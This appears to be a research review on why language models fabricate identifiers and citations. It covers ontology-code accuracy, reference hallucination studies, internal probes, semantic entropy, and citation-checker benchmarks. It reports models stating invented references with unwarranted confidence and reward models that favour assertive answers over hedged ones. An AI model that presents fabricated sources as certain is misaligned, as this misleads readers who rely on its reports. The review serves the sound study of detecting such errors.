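Medical codes are a good test of the theory because many are arbitrary by design. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) gave GPT-4 thousands of standard terms and asked for the matching identifiers. Besides HPO numbers, they tested Gene Ontology numbers for parts of the cell, accession numbers from the protein database UniProt, and gene symbols, which are short names meant to be memorable, such as NEFL for "neurofilament light chain". To estimate how often a model had seen each identifier, they counted its appearances in PubMed Central.

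| Identifier | Terms tested | Average count in PubMed Central | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO number | 18,800 | 1 | 8% |
| Gene Ontology number | 1,839 | 17 | 33% |
| UniProt accession number | 3,979 | 29 | 46% |
| Gene symbol | 3,974 | 11,366 | 95% |

The terms themselves were common, averaging at least 19,000 appearances in every group. But for HPO, the correlation between success and how often the term appeared was only 0.03, compared with 0.33 for how often its code appeared. A model can process thousands of articles about a symptom that never mention its code.

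Hier and colleagues then tested nine possible predictors of success, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms. Both models were right about 9% of the time for HPO terms and 17% or 18% of the time for Gene Ontology terms. The strongest predictors were measures of exposure, such as how often the identifier appeared in PubMed Central and how often curators had used the term to describe a disease or protein. The length of a term and its depth in the hierarchy mattered little.

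Curators had never used 40% of the HPO terms to describe a disease, or 54% of the Gene Ontology terms to describe a protein. Hier and colleagues call these groups of unused terms "ontology deserts". The models gave the right number for only 0.3% of the unused HPO terms and 0.4% of the unused Gene Ontology terms. The unused terms are probably the closest real cases to the unseen facts in Theorem 3.

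The deserts explain less than half of the HPO errors, though. If 40% of the terms have almost no correct answers and overall accuracy is 9%, accuracy on the other 60% must be about 15%. So the models also failed on most of the terms that curators do use. Many of those terms' codes are still rare in print, since the average HPO code appears in PubMed Central about once.

Unexpectedly, the models did better on HPO numbers that begin with 000, even after adjustment for exposure. Hier and colleagues suggest that this is because the models split such numbers into predictable pieces. A simpler possibility is that the models tend to start with 000 when a term is unfamiliar, which guarantees a wrong answer for the two-thirds of codes that start differently. The study tested neither explanation. The effect was negligible in the Gene Ontology, so it may result from how HPO assigns its numbers.

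### Teaching a model the codes

These results are correlations, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the models saw. Pericharla and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that controlled part of the models' exposure to that text. It included human genes, which have both a meaningful symbol and an arbitrary number. The gene for tumor protein p53, for example, has the symbol TP53 and the number HGNC:11998.

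Before any extra training, GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 98.7% of the genes and the right number for 8.5%. Both figures cover the same genes, so obscure genes cannot explain the gap. But the symbols appear in PubMed Central about 9,300 times on average, and the numbers about once, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of an identifier's meaning from the effect of how often the model saw it.

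The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, by training it further on chosen examples. For each set of codes, they used 600 pairs of a term and its code, wrote five different questions for each pair, and trained the model on the full set 20 times. They withheld another 600 pairs to test whether the model could work out codes it had not been taught.

| Task | Newly correct, trained pairs | Newly correct, withheld pairs | Newly wrong, withheld pairs |
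|---|---|---|---|
| Term to HPO number | 20.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Term to Gene Ontology number | 42.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gene name to symbol | 19.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Symbol to gene name | 50.5% | 24.7% | 3.7% |

Learning some of the arbitrary numbers did not help the model with the others. We would expect this from Theorem 3, because knowing the code for tremor gives no information about the code for ataxia. With gene symbols, training on one set did improve performance on the other. The net gain in the name-to-symbol task was only about 4 percentage points, because the model also lost 4.3% of the withheld pairs. The net gain in the other direction was 21 points.

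Pericharla and colleagues attribute this to meaning. The model's numerical representation of a gene symbol resembles that of the gene's name, but there is no such resemblance for the arbitrary codes. However, the fine-tuning may only have made it easier for the model to retrieve symbols already stored during pretraining, rather than teaching it to derive symbols from names. The researchers raise this possibility in an earlier version of the paper. Either explanation fits the failure on arbitrary codes, which contain no clues to their meaning and rarely appeared in the model's training data.

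How much a model memorises depends heavily on the set-up. In the earlier version, with 200 training pairs and a different selection of terms, the model learned 77% of the Gene Ontology numbers but only 2.5% of the HPO numbers. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the older Llama 2 7B on HPO terms and their numbers, and it was then right more than 99% of the time on the terms it had been taught. So a language model can store a large set of arbitrary codes if its training is thorough enough, but pretraining text does not repeat most codes that often.

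Accuracy also depends on whether the model is given the term or the code. GPT-4o gave the right HPO code for 8.8% of terms, but the right term for 0.0% of codes. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that this is because articles usually give the term before the code, so models get little practice at predicting the term from the code. Asking a model what a code means is therefore a poor way to check a code it has just produced.

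### Why are references so often wrong?

Models are notorious for inventing academic references, which seems to contradict the theory. Researchers publicise their work, so a typical article appears on its author's website and CV, on a publication server and in the reference lists of other articles. Kalai and colleagues point out that the singleton rate for references should therefore be low.

There is no logical contradiction, because Theorem 3 gives only a minimum. Errors can have other causes, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. They compare this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot complete both "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." correctly. Both end in "out of", so it must be wrong on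 them at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

This explanation is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not test it on references. Other studies allow a partial test. A database returns a title equally well whether someone entered it once or a thousand times. If a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, its accuracy should keep improving long after the first few repetitions, and larger networks should be more accurate on the same material.

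Niimi tested the effect of repetition by asking GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 pointed to real papers but had some wrong details, and 17 were to papers that do not exist. Niimi used citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper appears in the training text. Among the real papers, those cited more often had more accurate references. The correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and the similarity to the true reference was 0.75.

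Niimi also reports that accuracy starts to rise steeply at around 90 citations and that references become nearly perfect above 1,248. The second threshold is too precise, because it is the citation count of a single paper, the least cited in the group with near-perfect references. Niimi's own examples of errors include papers above that threshold, with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. In the last case, the model seems to have merged a famous paper with a later article by the same researchers and with surveys of the subject.

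Some parts of a reference need more repetition than others before a model gets them right. Titles and first authors improved at lower citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi found that the year's accuracy was unrelated to citation count, and concludes that models estimate the year from the topic. But the prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. Niimi compares four of the wrong references with the correct records, and the model dated all four 2023, so it may often have just copied the year from the sample.

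Other models show the same pattern. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attribute papers to their authors, and found that all three made fewer errors on papers with more citations. On one of the study's three measures, the hallucination rate for the most cited group of papers was still 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Those papers must appear many times in the training text, so a lack of exposure does not explain the remaining errors well.

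The best evidence on model size comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, and scored the 8,913 results for accuracy and relevance. The main analysis covers 16 open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. With P for the number of parameters and S for the number of academic works on the topic, the scores roughly follow:

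quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is in billions, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum, while having ten times as many works on the topic adds 0.46. By this formula, a model ten times larger would compensate for about 1,600 times less literature on a topic. Model size and the amount of literature together account for 60% of the variation in scores.

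Within Meta's Llama family, 72% of the largest model's references were fully verified, compared with 63% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 30% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models also recalled work that is cited less often. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405B version. Meta trained these two models on much the same text, so the difference is good evidence that storage capacity matters as well as exposure.

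At the other extreme, the smallest models mostly repeated templates. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

Smith and colleagues attribute the results to interference. A network stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap, and a weakly stored one gets lost among the others. Repetition strengthens a fact, and a larger network reduces the overlap. The researchers acknowledge that their data fit this account but do not rule out others. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. The other four researchers separately tested the service against human ratings, and in that check it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

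*GhostCite* (2026) repeated the same requests many times and measured how often the same titles came back. The score is 1 minus the ratio of different titles to total citations, so 100 citations with 42 different titles would score 0.58. Real references scored up to 0.58 on average, and fabricated ones up to 0.23. This suggests that the models retrieve real references from memory but put together new fabricated ones each time.

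Poor storage therefore explains much of the puzzle, but the puzzle's premise is also doubtful for identifiers. People often mention a paper by its title or first author and leave out the volume, pages and DOI. A famous paper's DOI can therefore be rare, just as a symptom can appear in thousands of articles that never give its HPO number. The singleton rate may well be low for titles but high for DOIs. None of these studies had access to the training data needed to count either.

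Making models larger helps least on topics with few published works, where scores are lowest. The best score in the study was 0.85, by DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, while GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek's model scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million academic works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the school dropout topic. This estimate is very rough and far outside the range they tested, and their published formula gives about 33 trillion. For topics this rare, they recommend giving the model a way to look up references.

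## Why does an invented identifier sound as certain as a real one?

An identifier doesn't show how likely the model rated it. "925 F.3d 1339" looks the same whether the model gave that page number a probability of 99% or 4%. The words around the identifier, even "I am certain", are a poor guide too, because they come from the same process. Researchers can often tell real identifiers from invented ones without looking them up, by repeating the question or measuring activity inside the model, but much of that information is missing from the wording of the answer.

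### Three kinds of confidence

Token probability is how likely the model rates each token before writing it. It reflects uncertainty about both the facts and the phrasing, since a model that has a fact stored can still split probability among several ways of stating it.

An internal signal of knowing is a pattern of activity that differs between things the model can recall and things it can't. Such a pattern can exist without affecting the answer.

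Expressed confidence is what the reader sees, such as "certainly", "I think", "80% sure" or a flat statement. Training a model to predict text does not ensure that these words match either of the other two. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that models produce confidence scores partly by imitating how people write in the training text.

Models have hardly any examples of tentative identifiers to imitate. People may write "I think it was a 2019 case" in an email, but by the time they publish a reference they have usually looked it up. The format also has no way to express doubt about whether a source exists. American lawyers put "see" or "cf." before a citation to show how the source supports their point, but they have no signal to show that the case may not exist. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* had models fill in five fields for each reference: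 title, authors, venue, year and DOI. In a complete record, all five look equally certain, even if the model had only the title stored.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for activity inside Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguishes known items from unknown ones. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler patterns called features. Some features were active almost only on known items, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown or the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

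These features also influenced the answers. When the researchers strengthened an unknown-name feature in the smallest chat model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening a known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model had no paper of his to recall. When researchers suppressed the familiar-name features, the model declined.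 But these interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, so the features probably explain only part of its behaviour.

If other models work similarly, this safeguard is poorly suited to identifiers. A request for the page number of a famous decision contains a very familiar name, but the model may have rarely seen the number itself.

### Asking the same question again

A model that has stored a fact should give the same answer each time, whereas a model that is guessing should vary. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested this idea on references. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics and searched the web for each title. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways:

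- Directly: does this paper exist? They asked ten times per wording and counted the yeses.
- Indirectly: who wrote it? They asked in three separate sessions and compared the names.

For ChatGPT, the indirect question separated real titles from invented ones better than direct questions did. ChatGPT also answered the direct question wrongly in *Mata v. Avianca*. For GPT-4, the two worked about equally well, with an AUC of 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct one. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

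Indirect questions fail when the title suggests an author. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the idea into a general measure. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how spread out the groups are. If p is the share of answers in a group, the simplest version is:

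semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum covers all the groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that we ask a model five times who wrote each of two articles, one real and one made up:

| | Real article | Made-up article |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Okafor and Lindqvist | Okafor and Lindqvist |
| Answer 2 | Lindqvist and Okafor | Lindqvist, with Okafor |
| Answer 3 | It was Okafor and Lindqvist | Chen and Patel |
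| Answer 4 | The authors are Okafor and Lindqvist | Maria Martins |
| Answer 5 | Okafor & Lindqvist | Reilly and Shah |
| Group sizes | 5 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.33 |

For the made-up article, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which contribute 0.37, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.32. The two columns score differently because we grouped the answers by meaning. If we had compared exact wording instead, both columns would contain five different answers and each would score ln 5, or 1.61.

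Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers. A measure based on the probabilities of the exact wording averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

The measure cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five matching wrong answers produce an entropy of zero. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B and found that all ten were identical for about 12% of the hallucinations.

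Models sometimes give a wrong answer even when they assign substantial probability to the correct one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where each selected an answer. In 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 20%.

Asking the same question repeatedly should work better for checking arbitrary digits than authors' names, because a title gives no clue to the paper's DOI, so wrong guesses should vary. But this can raise false alarms. Models often have a real paper's title stored but not its page numbers, so digits that vary between answers do not show that the paper itself is invented.

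### Detectors that read the model's activity

Repeating every question is slow and takes a lot of computation, especially for a long document. A probe needs less computation. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the text being written is false.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. They prompted models to write long, detailed answers, including some about landmark court cases and some with references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. The researchers trained the probes on these labels. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

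That is still not reliable enough for legal or medical work. The probe flagged 72% of the invented items at a threshold that also wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. If it did equally well on a brief with 90 real citations and 10 invented ones, it would flag about 9 of the real citations and 7 of the invented ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. The labels were also imperfect, since a human checker agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50.

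These probes may not detect a model's own uncertainty. A probe trained on one model worked almost as well on text that a different model had written, so it may measure how unfamiliar a name is rather than whether the model that wrote it was guessing.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* found a narrower signal. In Qwen2.5 32B, a probe trained on one part of a reference could detect errors in that part, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92, but was close to guessing on the other parts, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.59. A probe that is good at spotting false author names may therefore be useless for DOIs. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on many kinds of detail at once, which may be why they generalised better, even to mistakes in mathematics.

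### How the signal gets lost

Most users can't run probes or see token probabilities, so they ask the model how sure it is, which is usually the worst measure available. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by consistency across repeated answers, confidence expressed in words, and finally confidence stated as a number.

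In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, the correlation between the rating and the probability of the chosen answer averaged only 0.135. Many models gave nearly every answer a high rating, so the ratings did little to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

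Stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that it mainly reflects whether the model will stand by its answer. In his experiment at Google DeepMind, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, in four ordinary models and four reasoning models.

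The ordinary models' numerical confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for their token probabilities. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on which all four models got fewer than half the questions right.

Hedging words are not much more informative. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use words like "perhaps" consistently, even if they use them differently from people. They told 13 models to hedge when uncertain, and estimated the confidence behind each sentence by checking how many repeated answers contradicted it. They then averaged the confidence behind each hedge and tested how well that average predicted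 the confidence behind the same hedge elsewhere. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 percentage points on average within the same set of questions, and by 26 points on other sets.

Whether a model hedged was more informative than which hedge it used. Each model's ranking of hedges was fairly consistent across tasks, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A hedge is therefore worth a reader's attention, but little can be read into the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

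It is less clear why the internal signal does not affect the wording. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a Qwen model's activity contained information about both its accuracy and its stated confidence, but in almost unrelated directions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls the problem a readout failure, meaning that the process that writes the answer does not use the information. According to *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), stated confidence instead reflects whether the output looks plausible. If that holds for identifiers, it would explain much of why invented ones sound certain, because an invented citation with the right format looks plausible.

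Models have some ability to report on their internal states. Researchers at Anthropic inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models sometimes noticed the concept and named it correctly, but not reliably.

### Does preference training reward a confident tone?

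After pretraining, developers commonly collect human judgements about which of two answers is better. They train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model penalises hedging, the main model will learn to avoid it.

The reward models tested so far penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all of them preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to the same answers and found that every reward model it tested favoured the high scores. Presentation also matters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones.

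Studies disagree about whether instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, improves the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.287 for the tuned models and 0.191 for the base models. Terranova and colleagues found instead that tuning consistently made stated confidence better calibrated, although it made token probabilities worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also cites a 2023 finding that the stated confidence of preference-trained models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities.

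Differences in prompting may explain part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave the base models two worked examples but the tuned models only formatting instructions. They also found that example scores change the ratings a model gives, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

Preference training can't be the whole cause. The Qwen model whose stated confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy was a base model, which had not been through preference training. There is good evidence that reward models favour an assertive tone, but much weaker evidence that this created the gap between what a model can recall and how sure it sounds.

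Further training can also make models more likely to signal uncertainty. For instance, Google included examples of declining to answer when it trained the Gemma 2 chat models. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own answers, with hedges added to reflect how much those answers varied. The models' hedges then matched their uncertainty more closely, and the method is designed to leave the underlying answers unchanged.

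### What readers do with the tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that readers overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when they came with its usual explanations. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, readers estimated accuracy better and more reliably told right answers from wrong ones.

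Hedges help only if they appear where the AI is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people working alongside an AI partner. In one version, the researchers hedged every incorrect AI turn and no correct ones. People's acceptance of the incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed.

In another version, the system placed its own hedges using a measure of its uncertainty, and 69% of them marked errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%. Acceptance also fell, from 87% to 49%, on correct turns that the system hedged by mistake, and it rose from 56% to 62% on errors without a hedge. The experiment was small and the differences in this version were not statistically significant, so the size of each effect is uncertain. But even when every hedge was in the right place, people accepted about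 a third of the wrong turns.

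## How are fabrication rates measured, and what are they now?

Published rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, mainly because researchers set different tasks and count different things as errors. In one test from early 2026, two leading models with web search gave a faulty reference for 6% or 7% of their claims about research. Far more often, they cited a real source that did not support the claim.

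### Checking a citation

A full check has four steps, and many studies stop after the third.

1. Extract the reference. Software or a language model picks out the title, authors, date and identifier, along with the claim that cites them. This step finds no errors, but it can create them if it garbles the text of a PDF.
2. Look up the identifier in its registry, or search for the title if there is no identifier. This catches identifiers that match nothing. It also raises false alarms about real works that the registry lacks.
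3. Compare the record with the claimed title, authors and date. This catches misattached identifiers and corrupted details. Abbreviated titles cause false alarms here.
4. Read the source and decide whether it supports the claim. Only this step catches unsupported citations. It fails when the source is behind a paywall, or when the reader, human or AI, misjudges it.

Liu and colleagues measured how gaps in a registry affect AI checkers by having them verify court citations with CourtListener, a free database that lacks many American decisions. CourtListener returned nothing for 132 of the correct citations in the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash called 65.9% of these false, while GPT-5 called 25.0% false because it often checked other sources before deciding. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 that way and left 33 undecided.

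In the third step, harmless differences can look like errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to match, not just the first author's, another 310 references failed. About 27% of those failures were formatting differences, such as "Ó Séaghdha" in one record and "Séaghdha, Diarmuid Ó" in the other. A preprint and its journal version can also have different dates and DOIs, so a checker needs the records of both.

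Reading the sources takes the longest. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduates check just over 120 claims about research papers, which took around ten hours. The researchers then compared an AI judge's answers with those the postgraduates had agreed on. The judge matched them 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. An older judge that reads only search-engine snippets matched them 81.8% of the time on support. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so some of these questions are hard even for people.

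One claim in that study cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The reference was correct, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Smaller inventions are harder to spot. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of claims about court decisions, includes plausible details that the decisions never mention, such as a filing date or the trial judge's name.

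### The Princeton citation checker

Liu and colleagues, who work at Princeton, built a test for legal citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of what a court had decided, of which 258 were wrong. The test has five kinds of error:

- a citation to a case that does not exist
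- a real citation under another case's name
- the right case with the wrong page
- a quotation with one or two words changed
- a false account of what the court decided

A database lookup can expose the first two, as Liu and colleagues explain, but the other three require the text of the decision.

Their checker is a language model that can search legal databases and the web. It lists every case, quotation and legal point in the excerpt and marks each one as correct, false or pending. It updates the list after each search and stops after at most 30 steps.

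With GPT-5, the checker caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without the tools, but only 40.8% of the checker's warnings were right. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, caught fewer errors (62.8%), but about 76% of its warnings were right.

GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the false accounts, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Commercial publishers supply the official page numbers, and free databases often omit them. About a fifth of the decisions that the checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, a problem that a better model would not solve.

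Long documents would probably be harder. The typical excerpt had only two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000. GPT-5 used about 15 steps on each excerpt. When it missed a fake case, a wrong name or an altered quotation, it had run out of steps 36.7% of the time.

The checker also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made without AI. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* to volume 216 of the Federal Reporter instead of volume 276.

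### CiteAudit

*CiteAudit* includes a similar checker for academic references. It works in this order:

1. A model reads the PDF and extracts the details of each reference.
2. The system compares the reference with those it has already verified, and accepts a close match immediately.
3. Otherwise it searches Google, opens the top results and compares each detail.
4. If anything does not match, it searches Google Scholar and publishers' sites and compares again. A reference that still does not match counts as fake.

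A single wrong detail makes a reference count as "fake", so the label includes a real paper listed with the wrong co-author. The second step accepts any reference whose overall similarity to a verified one is above 0.92 out of 1. This looks risky for identifiers, because a reference with one wrong digit might pass.

The researchers compared the checker with other tools on two sets of references. The artificial set has 3,586 correct references and 2,500 fakes they made by altering real ones. The other set has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts and online records.

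| Tool | Fakes caught, artificial | Correct ones flagged, artificial | Fakes caught, real-world | Correct ones flagged, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

CiteAudit did best, though its own developers ran the comparison. The general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to, which may explain some of their errors.

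False-alarm rates differed widely between the two sets, although the researchers describe the results as consistent. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in one set and almost half in the other. The researchers' statistical test covered only the share of fakes GPTZero caught, which was 72% in both sets, and not its false-alarm rate, which rose from 17% to 47%. A tool's false-alarm rate on artificial data is therefore a poor guide to its rate on real manuscripts.

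When fakes are rare, wrongly flagging even 5% of correct references makes most warnings false. Suppose 10,000 references include 40 fakes, which is close to the estimated rate of invented references on arXiv in 2025. At the real-world rates above, CiteAudit would catch 38 of the fakes and flag about 514 correct references. Only about one warning in 15 would be right, so a person would still have to check each one.

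A verdict of real or fake also doesn't show which detail of a reference is wrong. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) provides test references with a separate label for each detail. They include 807 references from 647 papers that the organisers of ICLR 2026, an AI conference, rejected without review because of fabricated references.

### References from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models produced 69,557 references, which Naser searched for in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The best match in these databases gave each reference a score out of 100:

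score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Anything below 80% counted as hallucinated. By this standard, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates greatly overstate fabrication because real papers lose points when the model abbreviates their titles. Suppose a real title has ten different words and the model leaves out a four-word subtitle, so title similarity is 0.6. Even if the authors and year match perfectly, the score is 36 + 20 + 20 = 76, and the real paper counts as hallucinated.

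Naser's own checks suggest that this happened often. Of the supposedly hallucinated references, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. An AI checker with web search looked at 75 references in this range and judged 71 to be real.

| Cut-off | Lowest rate | Highest rate | All ten models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 11.4% | 56.8% | 41.7% |
| Below 65 | 9.3% | 23.8% | 17.4% |

The second row is the better estimate. Only 2.5% of all references scored below 30, which means they resembled nothing in the databases. Most of the others that scored below 65 looked like distorted versions of real titles.

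The cut-off also changes the ranking. With the lower one, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moves from fourth place to second and GPT-5-nano drops from second to fifth. With either cut-off, GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5, so a newer model from the same company is not always safer.

Naser also found that agreement between models helps identify real papers. Titles given by only one model matched a database record 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by three or more. Keeping only the titles that several models agree on would discard many real but obscure papers, since models mostly agree on famous ones.

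Liu and colleagues ran a comparable test for court citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the citation. The rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to a low of 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

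The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The cases GPT-3.5 cited had a median of over 500 citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Some of the later increase may therefore come from attempts at harder citations.

### References with search switched on

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a simpler task. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of a paper and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a format many scientists use for reference lists. The test covered 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. All three models had web search, and they used it for 97.4% of the entries.

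The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every detail. The models left out 10.1% of the details, invented 1.8%, took 1.0% from a different paper or the wrong version, and got 3.5% partly right.

A missing DOI is much less harmful than a wrong one. Models left out the DOI in 16.0% of cases and gave a wrong or incomplete one in about 8.5%.

Results depended heavily on the paper:

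| Correct details | Famous papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All details | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
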